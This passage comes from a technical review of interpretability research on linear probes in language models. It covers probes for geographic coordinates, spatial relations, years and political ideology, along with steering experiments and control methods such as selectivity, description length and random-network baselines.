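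Chen and colleagues edited the representation of a city's location more directly. They prompted GPT-Neo with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and changed the layer 12 activation at the end of the name. Eighty small steps that moved the probe's estimate closer to the true location raised the model's accuracy at naming the country by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps in the opposite direction reduced it almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its limit, so better coordinates could add little. That is possible, but steps that increase the probe's error have no target to stop at, so they can push an activation far outside its normal range, where almost any change would ruin the answer.

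A more specific test used a classifier the researchers had trained to predict the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They edited the activation for Tokyo until the probe decoded it as Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as expected if later layers use the location. The effect was too small to change the top answer.

### Maps learned from distances

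Nearby places often share languages, currencies and food, so it is hard to tell whether a model trained on ordinary text has learned their positions or these other similarities. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed the other similarities. (This is a different Park from the one who studied the causal inner product.) Small transformers were trained on solved geometry problems about 5,075 real cities identified only by arbitrary numbers, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The training data contained no coordinates, yet linear probes recovered the coordinates of the cities. In models trained on all seven kinds of problem, a map of the world was visible in the main directions of variation in their representations, without using any labels.

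This shows that next-token prediction can produce a map when the text depends on one. However, the models' internal maps differed greatly with the training task. Training on distances alone arranged the cities in threads, training on angles arranged them on a surface, and training on compass directions produced separate fragments. Probes still gave broadly similar maps for most of these models, which Park takes as a reminder that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

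Even if a probe can read a map from a model, the model may not use that map in the same way for every task. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the model trained on all seven tasks. After further training on angles between the new cities and the old, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was trained on distances instead, it could use them only for distances.

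Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on a similar world that differed only in their random seed. They then taught each model a new kind of angle problem, using cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on mixtures of the two. The models had nearly the same training loss, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 15 models that reached at least 30%, 7 had scored in the top tenth on a linear probe before learning the new problem, so the probe helped predict which models would do well but missed about half of them.

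The researchers also supplied the map directly, by adding a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the residual stream throughout training. Average accuracy on the mixtures rose from 17% to 90%, but stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. The right geometry therefore makes a large difference to what a model can do in this small world. Predicting ordinary text requires such calculations far less often, and a large language model can answer many questions about places from memorised facts.

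### Objects in a scene and turns on the spot

Models also have to handle positions they cannot have memorised, because the prompt has just described them. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt states it.

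If the model had three spatial axes, the directions for "left" and "right" would be opposite, and adding those for "above" and "left" would give the direction for "diagonally above and left". In layer 24, on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. Sums of two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the diagonals. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, all these figures rose to between 0.98 and 1. The three-dimensional space is therefore real, but it accounts for a small part of how the relations differ in the full activations.

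Tehenan and colleagues then steered the model along these directions and asked it where the object was. In 100 trials per direction, steering worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it has several tokens, but this does not explain why the single word "behind" did far worse. They counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word, so steering that only made the word "above" more likely would pass without changing the object's position in any scene the model represents.

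To keep track of turns, a model must compute something the prompt does not state. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which someone in a room sees an object, turns left or right by a multiple of 90 degrees, sees another object, and so on for two to five turns. The model has to name the object in view at the end. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but again, the prompt states both. The direction the person faces after several turns was much harder to decode. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, this information built up until about layer 20 of 28 and then faded.

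The model answered 48.7% of the puzzles correctly, while people got them all right. Yang and colleagues traced its answers to a few attention heads in the late layers, which collect the objects mentioned and choose one. The researchers conclude that these heads fail to connect the direction with the object seen there. Fine-tuning only 32 heads raised accuracy to 78.7%, which fits this account. Working through the turns in writing also helps. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96.6% that way and 70.0% when it answered at once.

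### Streets and years in newer models

The low score for New York led Gurnee and Tegmark to suggest that large enough models might learn detailed maps of individual cities. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, found little sign of this in three recent open models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. They gave the models coordinates in Los Angeles or London, asked for a description of the location, and compared it with Airbnb listings. Two models did worse than a listing picked at random, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a random listing is already written in the style of a listing.

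After fine-tuning on the listings, models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of the places they had trained on. In areas left out of training, models did better when they received each location as a continuous vector, where nearby places have similar vectors. When coordinates are text, two neighbouring addresses can differ in several digits, and the model has to learn that they are close.

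Research on dates has moved from studying historical figures to studying how models process years. *The Other Mind* (2025) trained linear probes on ten models and found that early layers represent a year mainly by its numerical size, while deeper layers also represent its distance from a reference year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) describes features in Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 that respond to the people, places and events of particular years between 2015 and 2024. A probe for dates could combine these features, just as a probe for places could combine features for country membership.

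van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested a use of dates that every writer needs. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2045 there" it should predict "will". In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction at the year's last token, in layers 4 to 22, that controls this choice. Swapping the component along it between two prompts switched the tense accordingly. They found no such direction in a network with random weights. The result shows that the model uses the direction to tell past from future, which takes much less than a full timeline. In early layers, swapping in a four-digit number that wasn't a date worked over 90% of the time, so at that depth the direction responds to anything that looks like a year.

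Researchers can infer which year a model treats as the present from the point where its tense changes, or they can ask it what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change both the implied and the stated year with a system prompt that gave a different year. The stated year changed in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the tense changed in only 1.7%. A researcher who wants to probe for "the current year" would first have to choose one of these years as the label.

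## Political perspective as a left–right axis

A senator's politics can't be measured directly, as a city's latitude can. Political probes usually use DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. These scores are estimates, so what a successful probe has found depends on the assumptions behind them.

### From roll-call votes to a score

DW-NOMINATE treats every lawmaker, and both possible outcomes of every vote, as points in a space of policies. Lawmakers tend to vote for the outcome nearer to them, with some randomness. On a single axis, a lawmaker at position $x$ votes yea with probability

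$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi\Big(\beta\big[e^{-w^2(x-z_{\text{yea}})^2/2}-e^{-w^2(x-z_{\text{nay}})^2/2}\big]\Big)$$

Here $z_{\text{yea}}$ and $z_{\text{nay}}$ are the positions of the two outcomes, $\beta$ sets how closely votes follow positions, $w$ is the weight of the axis, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a bill stands at −0.3 and the existing law at 0.5. With $\beta = 15$ and $w = 0.5$, a lawmaker at −0.4 has a 92% probability of voting for the bill, one at 0 has a 62% probability, and one at 0.6 has an 8% probability.

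The algorithm uses only the recorded votes, not the text of bills. It searches for the positions of lawmakers and outcomes that make those votes most probable, so lawmakers who usually vote together end up close together. Researchers decide afterwards what the axis means. *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* describes the first dimension as government intervention in the economy for most of US history and as liberal against conservative in the modern period. A second dimension captures divisions that matter in some periods, such as those over region and race. Probing studies use only the first dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

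Some technical choices have little effect on the scores. Voteview, the project that publishes them, reports a correlation of 0.977 on the first dimension between DW-NOMINATE and an older version for members of the House. The assumption that lawmakers vote for the nearer outcome matters more. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a help page for software that computes the scores, warns that the method does not account for protest votes. If a left-wing Democrat rejects a Democratic bill as too timid, that vote looks the same as a Republican's, and the algorithm moves the Democrat towards the centre. Party discipline causes a similar problem, because a member who follows the leadership reluctantly gets the same score as one who agrees with it.

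### 552 lawmakers and three models

Kim and colleagues used the scores for the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021, before Llama-2's training data ended in September 2022. The 552 politicians are 449 members of the House, 102 senators and the president. The researchers probed Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama-2 that other developers fine-tuned for conversation. They recorded the activations before the model began writing the requested statement, so the probes had little information beyond the lawmaker's name. They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers and used it to predict the scores of the other half.

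The table gives Spearman correlations. The first five rows are for the best single attention head.

| Measure | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Linear probe, cubed scores | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| Linear probe, sine of ten times the score | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Linear probe, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
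| Transfer to news outlets (32 heads) | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and rated slant | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

The shuffled scores test whether attention heads hold enough information to fit arbitrary labels, and the heads do not. The correlations of about 0.15 are above zero because the researchers kept the best of 1,024 heads, and a few will fit the shuffled scores by chance.

The sine test is less clear. Taking the sine of ten times the score scrambles the order of the lawmakers, so a probe that reads ideology along a line should fail. The probe still reached about 0.55. One likely reason is that the scrambled label still separates the parties. At −0.4, a typical score for a Democrat, the sine is 0.76, and at 0.5, a typical score for a Republican, it is −0.96.

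Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within either party, so we cannot tell whether the probes distinguish moderate Democrats from left-wing ones or mostly distinguish Democrats from Republicans, which would be enough for a high score.

### News outlets and single words

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models could have memorised them. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts for a report by each of 400 US news outlets. The predictions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates each article using a panel of at least three analysts, including one each from the left, right and centre.

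News outlets have no voting record in Congress, so memorised scores cannot explain this result. The models must represent something that lawmakers and outlets share, which could be a position on a liberal to conservative scale or how often the name appears near "Republican" or "Democrat". Vicuna had the best probes for lawmakers but the weakest transfer to outlets, so a higher probe score did not mean a more general direction, at least among these three models.

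The researchers also had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and applied a probe to each token. In Mistral, the words "immigration can cause problems" scored as conservative, and a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body scored as liberal. This is good evidence that the direction also responds to political content, because no lawmaker's name was involved. But the examples were selected, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic test to others.

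### Steering on nine issues

For the steering experiment, Kim and colleagues asked the models for essays on nine issues while adding multiples of the probes' weights to the 16 to 96 most predictive heads. They used seven strengths from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative), which gave 1,134 essays. Ten people, chosen for political balance, rated 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average human ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.91), so the researchers used GPT-4o to rate them all.

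The last row of the table shows how well steering strength predicted the rated slant when at least 64 heads were steered. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science, where there may be fewer distinct positions to move between. Stronger steering damaged the text, and beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the outputs were coherent. Even below that limit, one essay steered to the right said that people should be able to marry someone of any gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

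Steering also worked for two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike. The prompt summarised each event in neutral bullet points. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.47, from 21 essays each. The model supported the energy law whichever way it was steered, but the left-leaning text stressed the climate and disadvantaged communities, while the right-leaning text stressed dependence on Russia and China. The direction therefore affects the model's arguments as well as its position.

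In Llama-2, steering the heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 with the rated slant, but steering those in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect (−0.022). Yet some of the later heads predict ideology very well. Head 5 in layer 26 reached a correlation of 0.840, the seventh highest of all 1,024 heads. These heads may carry a copy of the information that arrives too late for the model to use.

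### Party labels from 190,491 tweets

Roll-call scores measure how politicians vote, but language models learn mostly from what people write, so *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labelled with its author's party. The probes read the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token of each tweet. Cross-validated AUC was close to chance in the first layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the direction was stable there and enough layers remained to process the change.

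At layer 18, the trained probe had an AUC of 0.945 (0.935 with cross-validation), while using the difference between the two parties' mean activations as the probe gave only 0.715. Unrelated variation between tweets would be enough to produce a gap like this, so it need not mean, as Tam takes it to, that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. The trained probe is itself a single direction. Suppose the parties' averages differ by 1 on each of two independent coordinates. Within each party, both coordinates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2.5 for the first, which mostly reflects the topic of the tweet, and 0.5 for the second. The difference of means gives both coordinates equal weight and has an AUC of about 0.71. The best linear probe gives the noisy coordinate very little weight and has an AUC of about 0.93.

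When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time, partly because many tweets have no political content. Suppose a share $f$ of each party's tweets gives no clue and the rest are perfectly clear. Accuracy is then $1-f/2$, and AUC is $1-f^2/2$ because a comparison between two tweets is decided by chance only if neither gives a clue. An accuracy of 64.4% would mean $f = 0.71$ and an AUC of about 0.75, so uninformative tweets cannot explain the whole difference between the model's accuracy and the probe's AUC. The activations therefore contain information about the author that the model's answer does not reflect.

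Some of that information may not be political. A few hundred people wrote all these tweets, and Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each person's tweets in a single fold. The probe may therefore partly identify individual members by their favourite phrases and hashtags.

Tam then steered the model along the direction on 150 prompts. After "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", steering left made the model describe a study by the Economic Policy Institute showing gains for workers, and steering right made it describe one by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, showing costs for families. For "Repealing Obamacare would", the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it. The model often invented statements and attributed them to real politicians of the appropriate party. Steering had uneven effects on prompts without political content. It shifted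 the model's advice on where to live between Austin and Portland on one side and Oklahoma City and Omaha on the other, but barely changed its advice on which car to buy. Tam gives only examples and does not report how often the text moved in the intended direction.

### What remains after the direction is gone

Removing this direction did not always make the model's text neutral, as it should have if the model's political slant lay entirely along it. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of the senator's office. But it continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, and its text about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

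Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true at once:

- The model may lean left as a whole, because of its training text or the people who rated its answers, and such a bias could be spread across all its weights.
- Partisanship may take up several dimensions, of which the probe found the main one.
- Later layers may restore the signal from other copies of the information.

A general lean to the left doesn't fit the conservative answer on Medicare for All. Removing several directions, or training new probes on later layers after the removal, would help distinguish the other two explanations.

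A simpler explanation, suggested by a follow-up study, may be that removing the direction changes the model's activations very little. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) projected the same model's activations for 84 prompts onto the direction and found an average score of 0.169. Removing the direction sets that score to 0. To steer the model, Tam added three units of the direction, which changes the score by 6. Steering therefore pushes the activation far outside its usual range along this direction, while removal makes only a small change within that range. This means a direction can have large effects under steering and still explain little of the slant in ordinary text.

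### Four things a probe might read

The experiments so far use "political perspective" to mean four different things. The first is the author's party, which Tam's labels record. The second is the views of a persona the prompt asks the model to imitate, such as one of the lawmakers or news outlets. The third is the slant readers find in a text, regardless of who wrote it. The fourth is the model's own leaning, which is the position it takes when it isn't asked to imitate anyone.

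An author's party, a text's slant, the persona a model adopts and the model's own leaning often go together, which is why one probe can seem to detect all of them. But they can also differ. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets greetings every December for Festivus, a joke holiday from a television comedy, and such a tweet has a Republican author but no slant. A model that writes a speech for Bernie Sanders adopts a left-wing persona without changing its own leaning. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Zhang found a political direction that carried over to detecting bias in text but not to simulating how people vote.

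Inferring a model's own political leaning from a probe is especially risky. In the follow-up study, Tam gave the same 84 prompts to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the Instruct model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The base model often wrote as a partisan. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model listed arguments on both sides, yet its average score was 0.169, about twice the average of 0.080 for Republican tweets. Taken literally, the probe would place this balanced text to the right of the average Republican in Congress.

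Tam traced the score with a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets. A constant term that reflects the average congressional tweet accounted for 68% of it. Most of the contribution from individual features came from one that responds to numbered lists, citations and other marks of formal writing, which Republicans in the sample happened to use more. The five features Tam had identified as political were inactive on all 84 prompts. The probe's zero point therefore depends on the tweets and is weak evidence of where neutral text should fall.

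Kim and colleagues' probes show a similar mismatch. On ordinary essays without steering, Mistral's average probe score was 0.143, which is slightly conservative, and the other two models also scored just above zero. In the steering experiment, however, GPT-4o placed the unsteered statements of all three models on the liberal side. The two experiments used different prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but anyone using such probes to monitor a model's politics needs to calibrate them on neutral text first.

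Steering along single political features changed what the base model wrote but left the Instruct model's text balanced. Tam concludes that the Instruct model's training cut the connection between its partisan representation and its output. That conclusion is too strong, because Tam's earlier study produced partisan text from the same Instruct model by steering along the whole direction. The connection seems to have weakened, so that stronger steering is needed to affect the output.

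Most researchers measure a model's own political leaning by asking it questions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire with an economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. Tam objects that such tests force a choice, and that a model allowed to qualify its answers may show no leaning.

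A single left–right position may also describe a language model less well than a politician, because it leaves out much of what the model would say about particular issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how consistently members of Congress and language models side with one party on bills. It codes each vote as +1 or −1 and reports a median variance of 0.19 for the members and 0.66 for the models, which correspond to siding with the same party about 95% and 79% of the time. On Supreme Court cases, the variance was 0.30 for the justices and 0.99 for the models, which is close to an even split.

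### One axis or several

A single axis suits recent US politics because opinions on different issues have become correlated. People who want higher taxes on the rich also tend to support abortion rights and action on climate change. A probe trained on American politicians cannot distinguish these opinions because they rarely vary separately in its training data. A party that favours both redistribution and strict social rules would score somewhere in the middle, like a party with moderate views on everything.

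Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, replaced the single axis with four, each with a left and a right end:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation |
| Civil | liberty | authority |
| Society | progress | tradition |

GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. Left–right directions were then computed in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods: the difference of means, the first principal component of the differences between paired statements, and logistic regression. Logistic regression was the most accurate, with averages of 92% to 96% at the best layers.

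In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the principal-component directions for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although economic equality is a left-wing concept and civil authority a right-wing one. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model mixes up left and right in early layers and separates the concepts later. But a principal component captures whatever varies most between the paired statements. In an early layer, that could be length or wording, so the shared direction might have nothing to do with politics.

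The comparison with a single-axis probe is better evidence. A probe trained only on left versus right, without the four dimensions, did almost as well as the specific probes on held-out statements from the same collection. It became less accurate on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias website, while the specific probes remained accurate. The four dimensions therefore helped mainly on text from other sources. However, GPT-4o wrote all the training statements, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o portrays each side.

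A single left–right axis describes political perspective reasonably well within one issue. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) plots Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B activations for left, centre and right texts about the economy and about globalization. The three groups fall in order along one main direction. The centre texts also form a dense band perpendicular to that direction, so they have something in common besides their intermediate position on the axis.

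Political scientists who compare countries usually use at least two axes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), experts place parties on an economic left–right scale and a cultural scale, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Parliamentary votes alone were enough to recover 81% to 97% of the variance in these positions. Votes can therefore provide labels for two separate probes, and only convention limits a study to the economic scale.

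In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), prompts with a left-wing or right-wing framing moved models' written answers on the economic and social scales together. This would be expected if a single direction controlled both, but the paper says its data do not identify the mechanism. A model that had only learned which opinions usually occur together would behave the same way.

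### Other countries and languages

Kim and colleagues applied their American probes for Llama-2 to 411 political parties in other countries, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes party programmes. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The four countries with high correlations are all English-speaking, so the result could reflect either politics similar to that of the United States or better coverage in the training data.

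Nourji trained new probes for the European Parliament instead of reusing American ones. The labels were scores that political scientists had computed for 695 members between 1999 and 2004, using the same method as for Congress. Nourji used only the first dimension of these scores. The second separates supporters from opponents of European integration. The table gives the correlation for the best head.

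| Politicians and prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, name reversal only | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Probes for three Congresses from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the low European scores. English text probably mentions most European members less often than members of Congress, and left and right may mean something different in a parliament with 15 countries and many parties.

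For the last row of the table, Nourji asked the models only to reverse the letters of each American politician's name. The prompt had nothing to do with politics, but the probes recovered most of the left–right ordering. Much of what Kim and colleagues measured is therefore the model's associations with a name, whether or not it is about to speak as that person. Asking for a political statement raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.20, so adopting the persona added at most that much in this comparison.

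Nourji also ranked all the heads by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, while the rankings for the name-reversal task matched them less well, at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology. However, the prompts for the two parliaments had almost the same wording, while the reversal prompt was quite different. Heads that collect facts about a named person might rank highly with the parliament prompts, whatever label was being predicted. Probing for the politicians' ages with the same prompts would test this.

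Steering gives more direct evidence that languages share a political direction. Gurgurov and colleagues trained probes on 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative, and the probe on the best attention head in Llama-3.1-8B classified them with 90% accuracy. They then steered 256 heads along the difference between the liberal and conservative means. The steering moved the model's answers on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction in English, and in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

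At one strength, steering the Turkish answers in the liberal direction raised the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies from 0.6 to 32.8 on a 62-question test. In English and Slovenian, the number stayed below 2. With about half the Turkish answers missing, a shift in the average position is less convincing, because the questions the model still answered may not be typical.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, argue that a model's political directions do not align across languages, and that steering should correct for this. Their method rotates the activations for each language to match those for English, then applies one shared steering vector, more weakly where the model is uncertain. They report less political bias in Mistral and DeepSeek models with little loss of quality. The two studies together suggest that the directions overlap but differ, since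 English vectors could not have moved Turkish answers if the directions had nothing in common. Using English as the reference also makes the political divisions found in English text the standard for every other language.

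## Does the information come from the model or from word statistics?

Probes recover much of a senator's ideology even when the prompt only asks the model to reverse the letters of the senator's name. Probes for latitude can score well by detecting which country a city is in. Interpreting these scores requires knowing where they come from. The probe may have enough weights to fit almost any labels. The activation may contain so many varied numbers that some weighted sum matches the label, whether or not training put that information there. Or the model may have stored which words tend to occur together, which much simpler methods also record. Each possibility has its own control experiment, and a result can pass one and fail another.

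### What a probe can fit on its own

A linear probe on $d$ coordinates can fit any labels for up to $d+1$ examples. With binary labels it can often fit more, because only the sign of the score has to be right. A linear boundary can still separate random labels about half the time at $2(d+1)$ examples, which is 8,194 for the residual stream of Llama-2-7b.

Testing on held-out items exposes this kind of fit, because random labels on the training items carry no information about new ones. This works only if the test items are new, and the same words recur across sentences. A part-of-speech probe that has memorised "dog" as a noun will correctly label nearly every "dog" in the test sentences without using any grammatical information in the activations.

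Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 parts of speech, keeping each tag's normal frequency. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

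| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real grammatical tags and by 21.6 points on random tags, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, even for someone who doubts that concepts are directions. But the linear probe also memorised a great deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

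Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe predict both kinds of tag.

Accuracy on random tags may depend on the activations as well as on the probe. If it came from the probe alone, the probe should reach the same accuracy with any activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this dependence as an objection. Its own method, which probes a model through prompts, reached 74.5% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

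In a list of cities or politicians, each name occurs only once, so memorising names doesn't help with the held-out ones, and the control amounts to shuffling the labels. The ideology probes passed that test easily. Other studies design a control for whichever shortcut a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early activations work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information beyond position.

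Another approach measures how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the online version. The probe predicts each label after training on the examples before it, and each label $y_t$ adds $-\log p(y_t)$ to the total. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels. Each adds 1 bit while the probe is guessing and 0.074 bits once the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95. If a probe reaches that level after 100 examples on one set of activations and after 5,000 on another, the totals are about 833 and 5,370 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate on both, but the pattern is much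 easier to find in the first set.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This reading is fair if "encodes" means only that the information was in the vector before anyone trained a probe. High selectivity doesn't show that the language model worked out the information, because probes on vectors from an untrained network or from word counts can also have high selectivity.

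### Random networks that a probe can read

Users of probes have worried about untrained networks since Alain and Bengio found that random layers made digits easier to classify. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain how general the problem is in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Each output of a network with random weights is an arbitrary wavy function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate any reasonably smooth function, much as enough sine waves can reproduce a sound. A linear probe on a wide enough untrained network can therefore decode a label that varies smoothly with the input.

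In one demonstration, a fixed random formula turned the two coordinates of each point in a square into 256 numbers, and a small network processed them. A probe then predicted the coordinates from the network's outputs. Once the network had about 100 outputs, the probe did as well when the network's weights were random as when they were trained, with an R² close to 1.

To tell the two networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the regression backwards. Instead of predicting the labels $z$ from the activations $f$, they predicted the activations from the labels:

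$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - Wz - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

This reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that the labels account for. Suppose an activation has ten uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, one of which is latitude. A probe recovers latitude perfectly, but latitude accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

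With 1,024 outputs, the random network had a reverse R² of about 0.2. A network trained to output the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, reached 0.99. Without the penalty, it reached 0.78, although a probe could read the coordinates from it equally well. The penalty matters because a network needs large weights to read a label from a direction with little variance, so training alone doesn't make a network organise its activations around the label.

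Reverse predictivity is one of three diagnostics that Kutluozen and colleagues propose. The second, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions along which the activations vary most are linear functions of the labels. The third is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another.

Apart from the simulation, they ran these tests on vision models, not language models. They tested DINOv3-B/16 on drawings of people and animals whose positions they had set. A probe predicted the positions with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy, which rose to 0.66 with a better-chosen penalty. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Even 12 ideally placed labels could not have reached 1, because the activations vary in far more than 12 directions. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions accounted for 35% of the attainable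 maximum in the trained model and 5% in the untrained one. When probes trained on one style were tested on the other, their correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. DINOv3 has evidently learned something about position, but position accounts for a modest part of its activations.

From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The probe predicted positions more accurately in the larger model, even though positions accounted for less of that model's activity. Comparing probe scores across models of different sizes can therefore mislead. Probes for places also score higher on larger language models, but this does not necessarily mean that geography is more central to those models.

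A low reverse R² for latitude in a language model would not be surprising, since the activation for a city also has to hold its language, size, climate and much else. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score rules out only that the labels dominate the activations. Their argument about random networks is weaker for facts about named things, because Oslo's latitude can't be computed from its letters the way an object's position in a drawing can be computed from the pixels. An untrained language model could place a held-out city only through clues in the spelling, such as "San" or "-burg", so a good map must depend partly on the training text. The argument applies better to the tone of a review, because an untrained model's activations still reflect which words occurred, and the probe can learn from its training labels which words are positive.

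### City maps from newspapers

Methods that do little more than count words can recover a good deal of geography from training text. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took samples of three newspapers, counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph, and compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word. They used these numbers to measure the similarity between the names of every pair of 50 large US cities, and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

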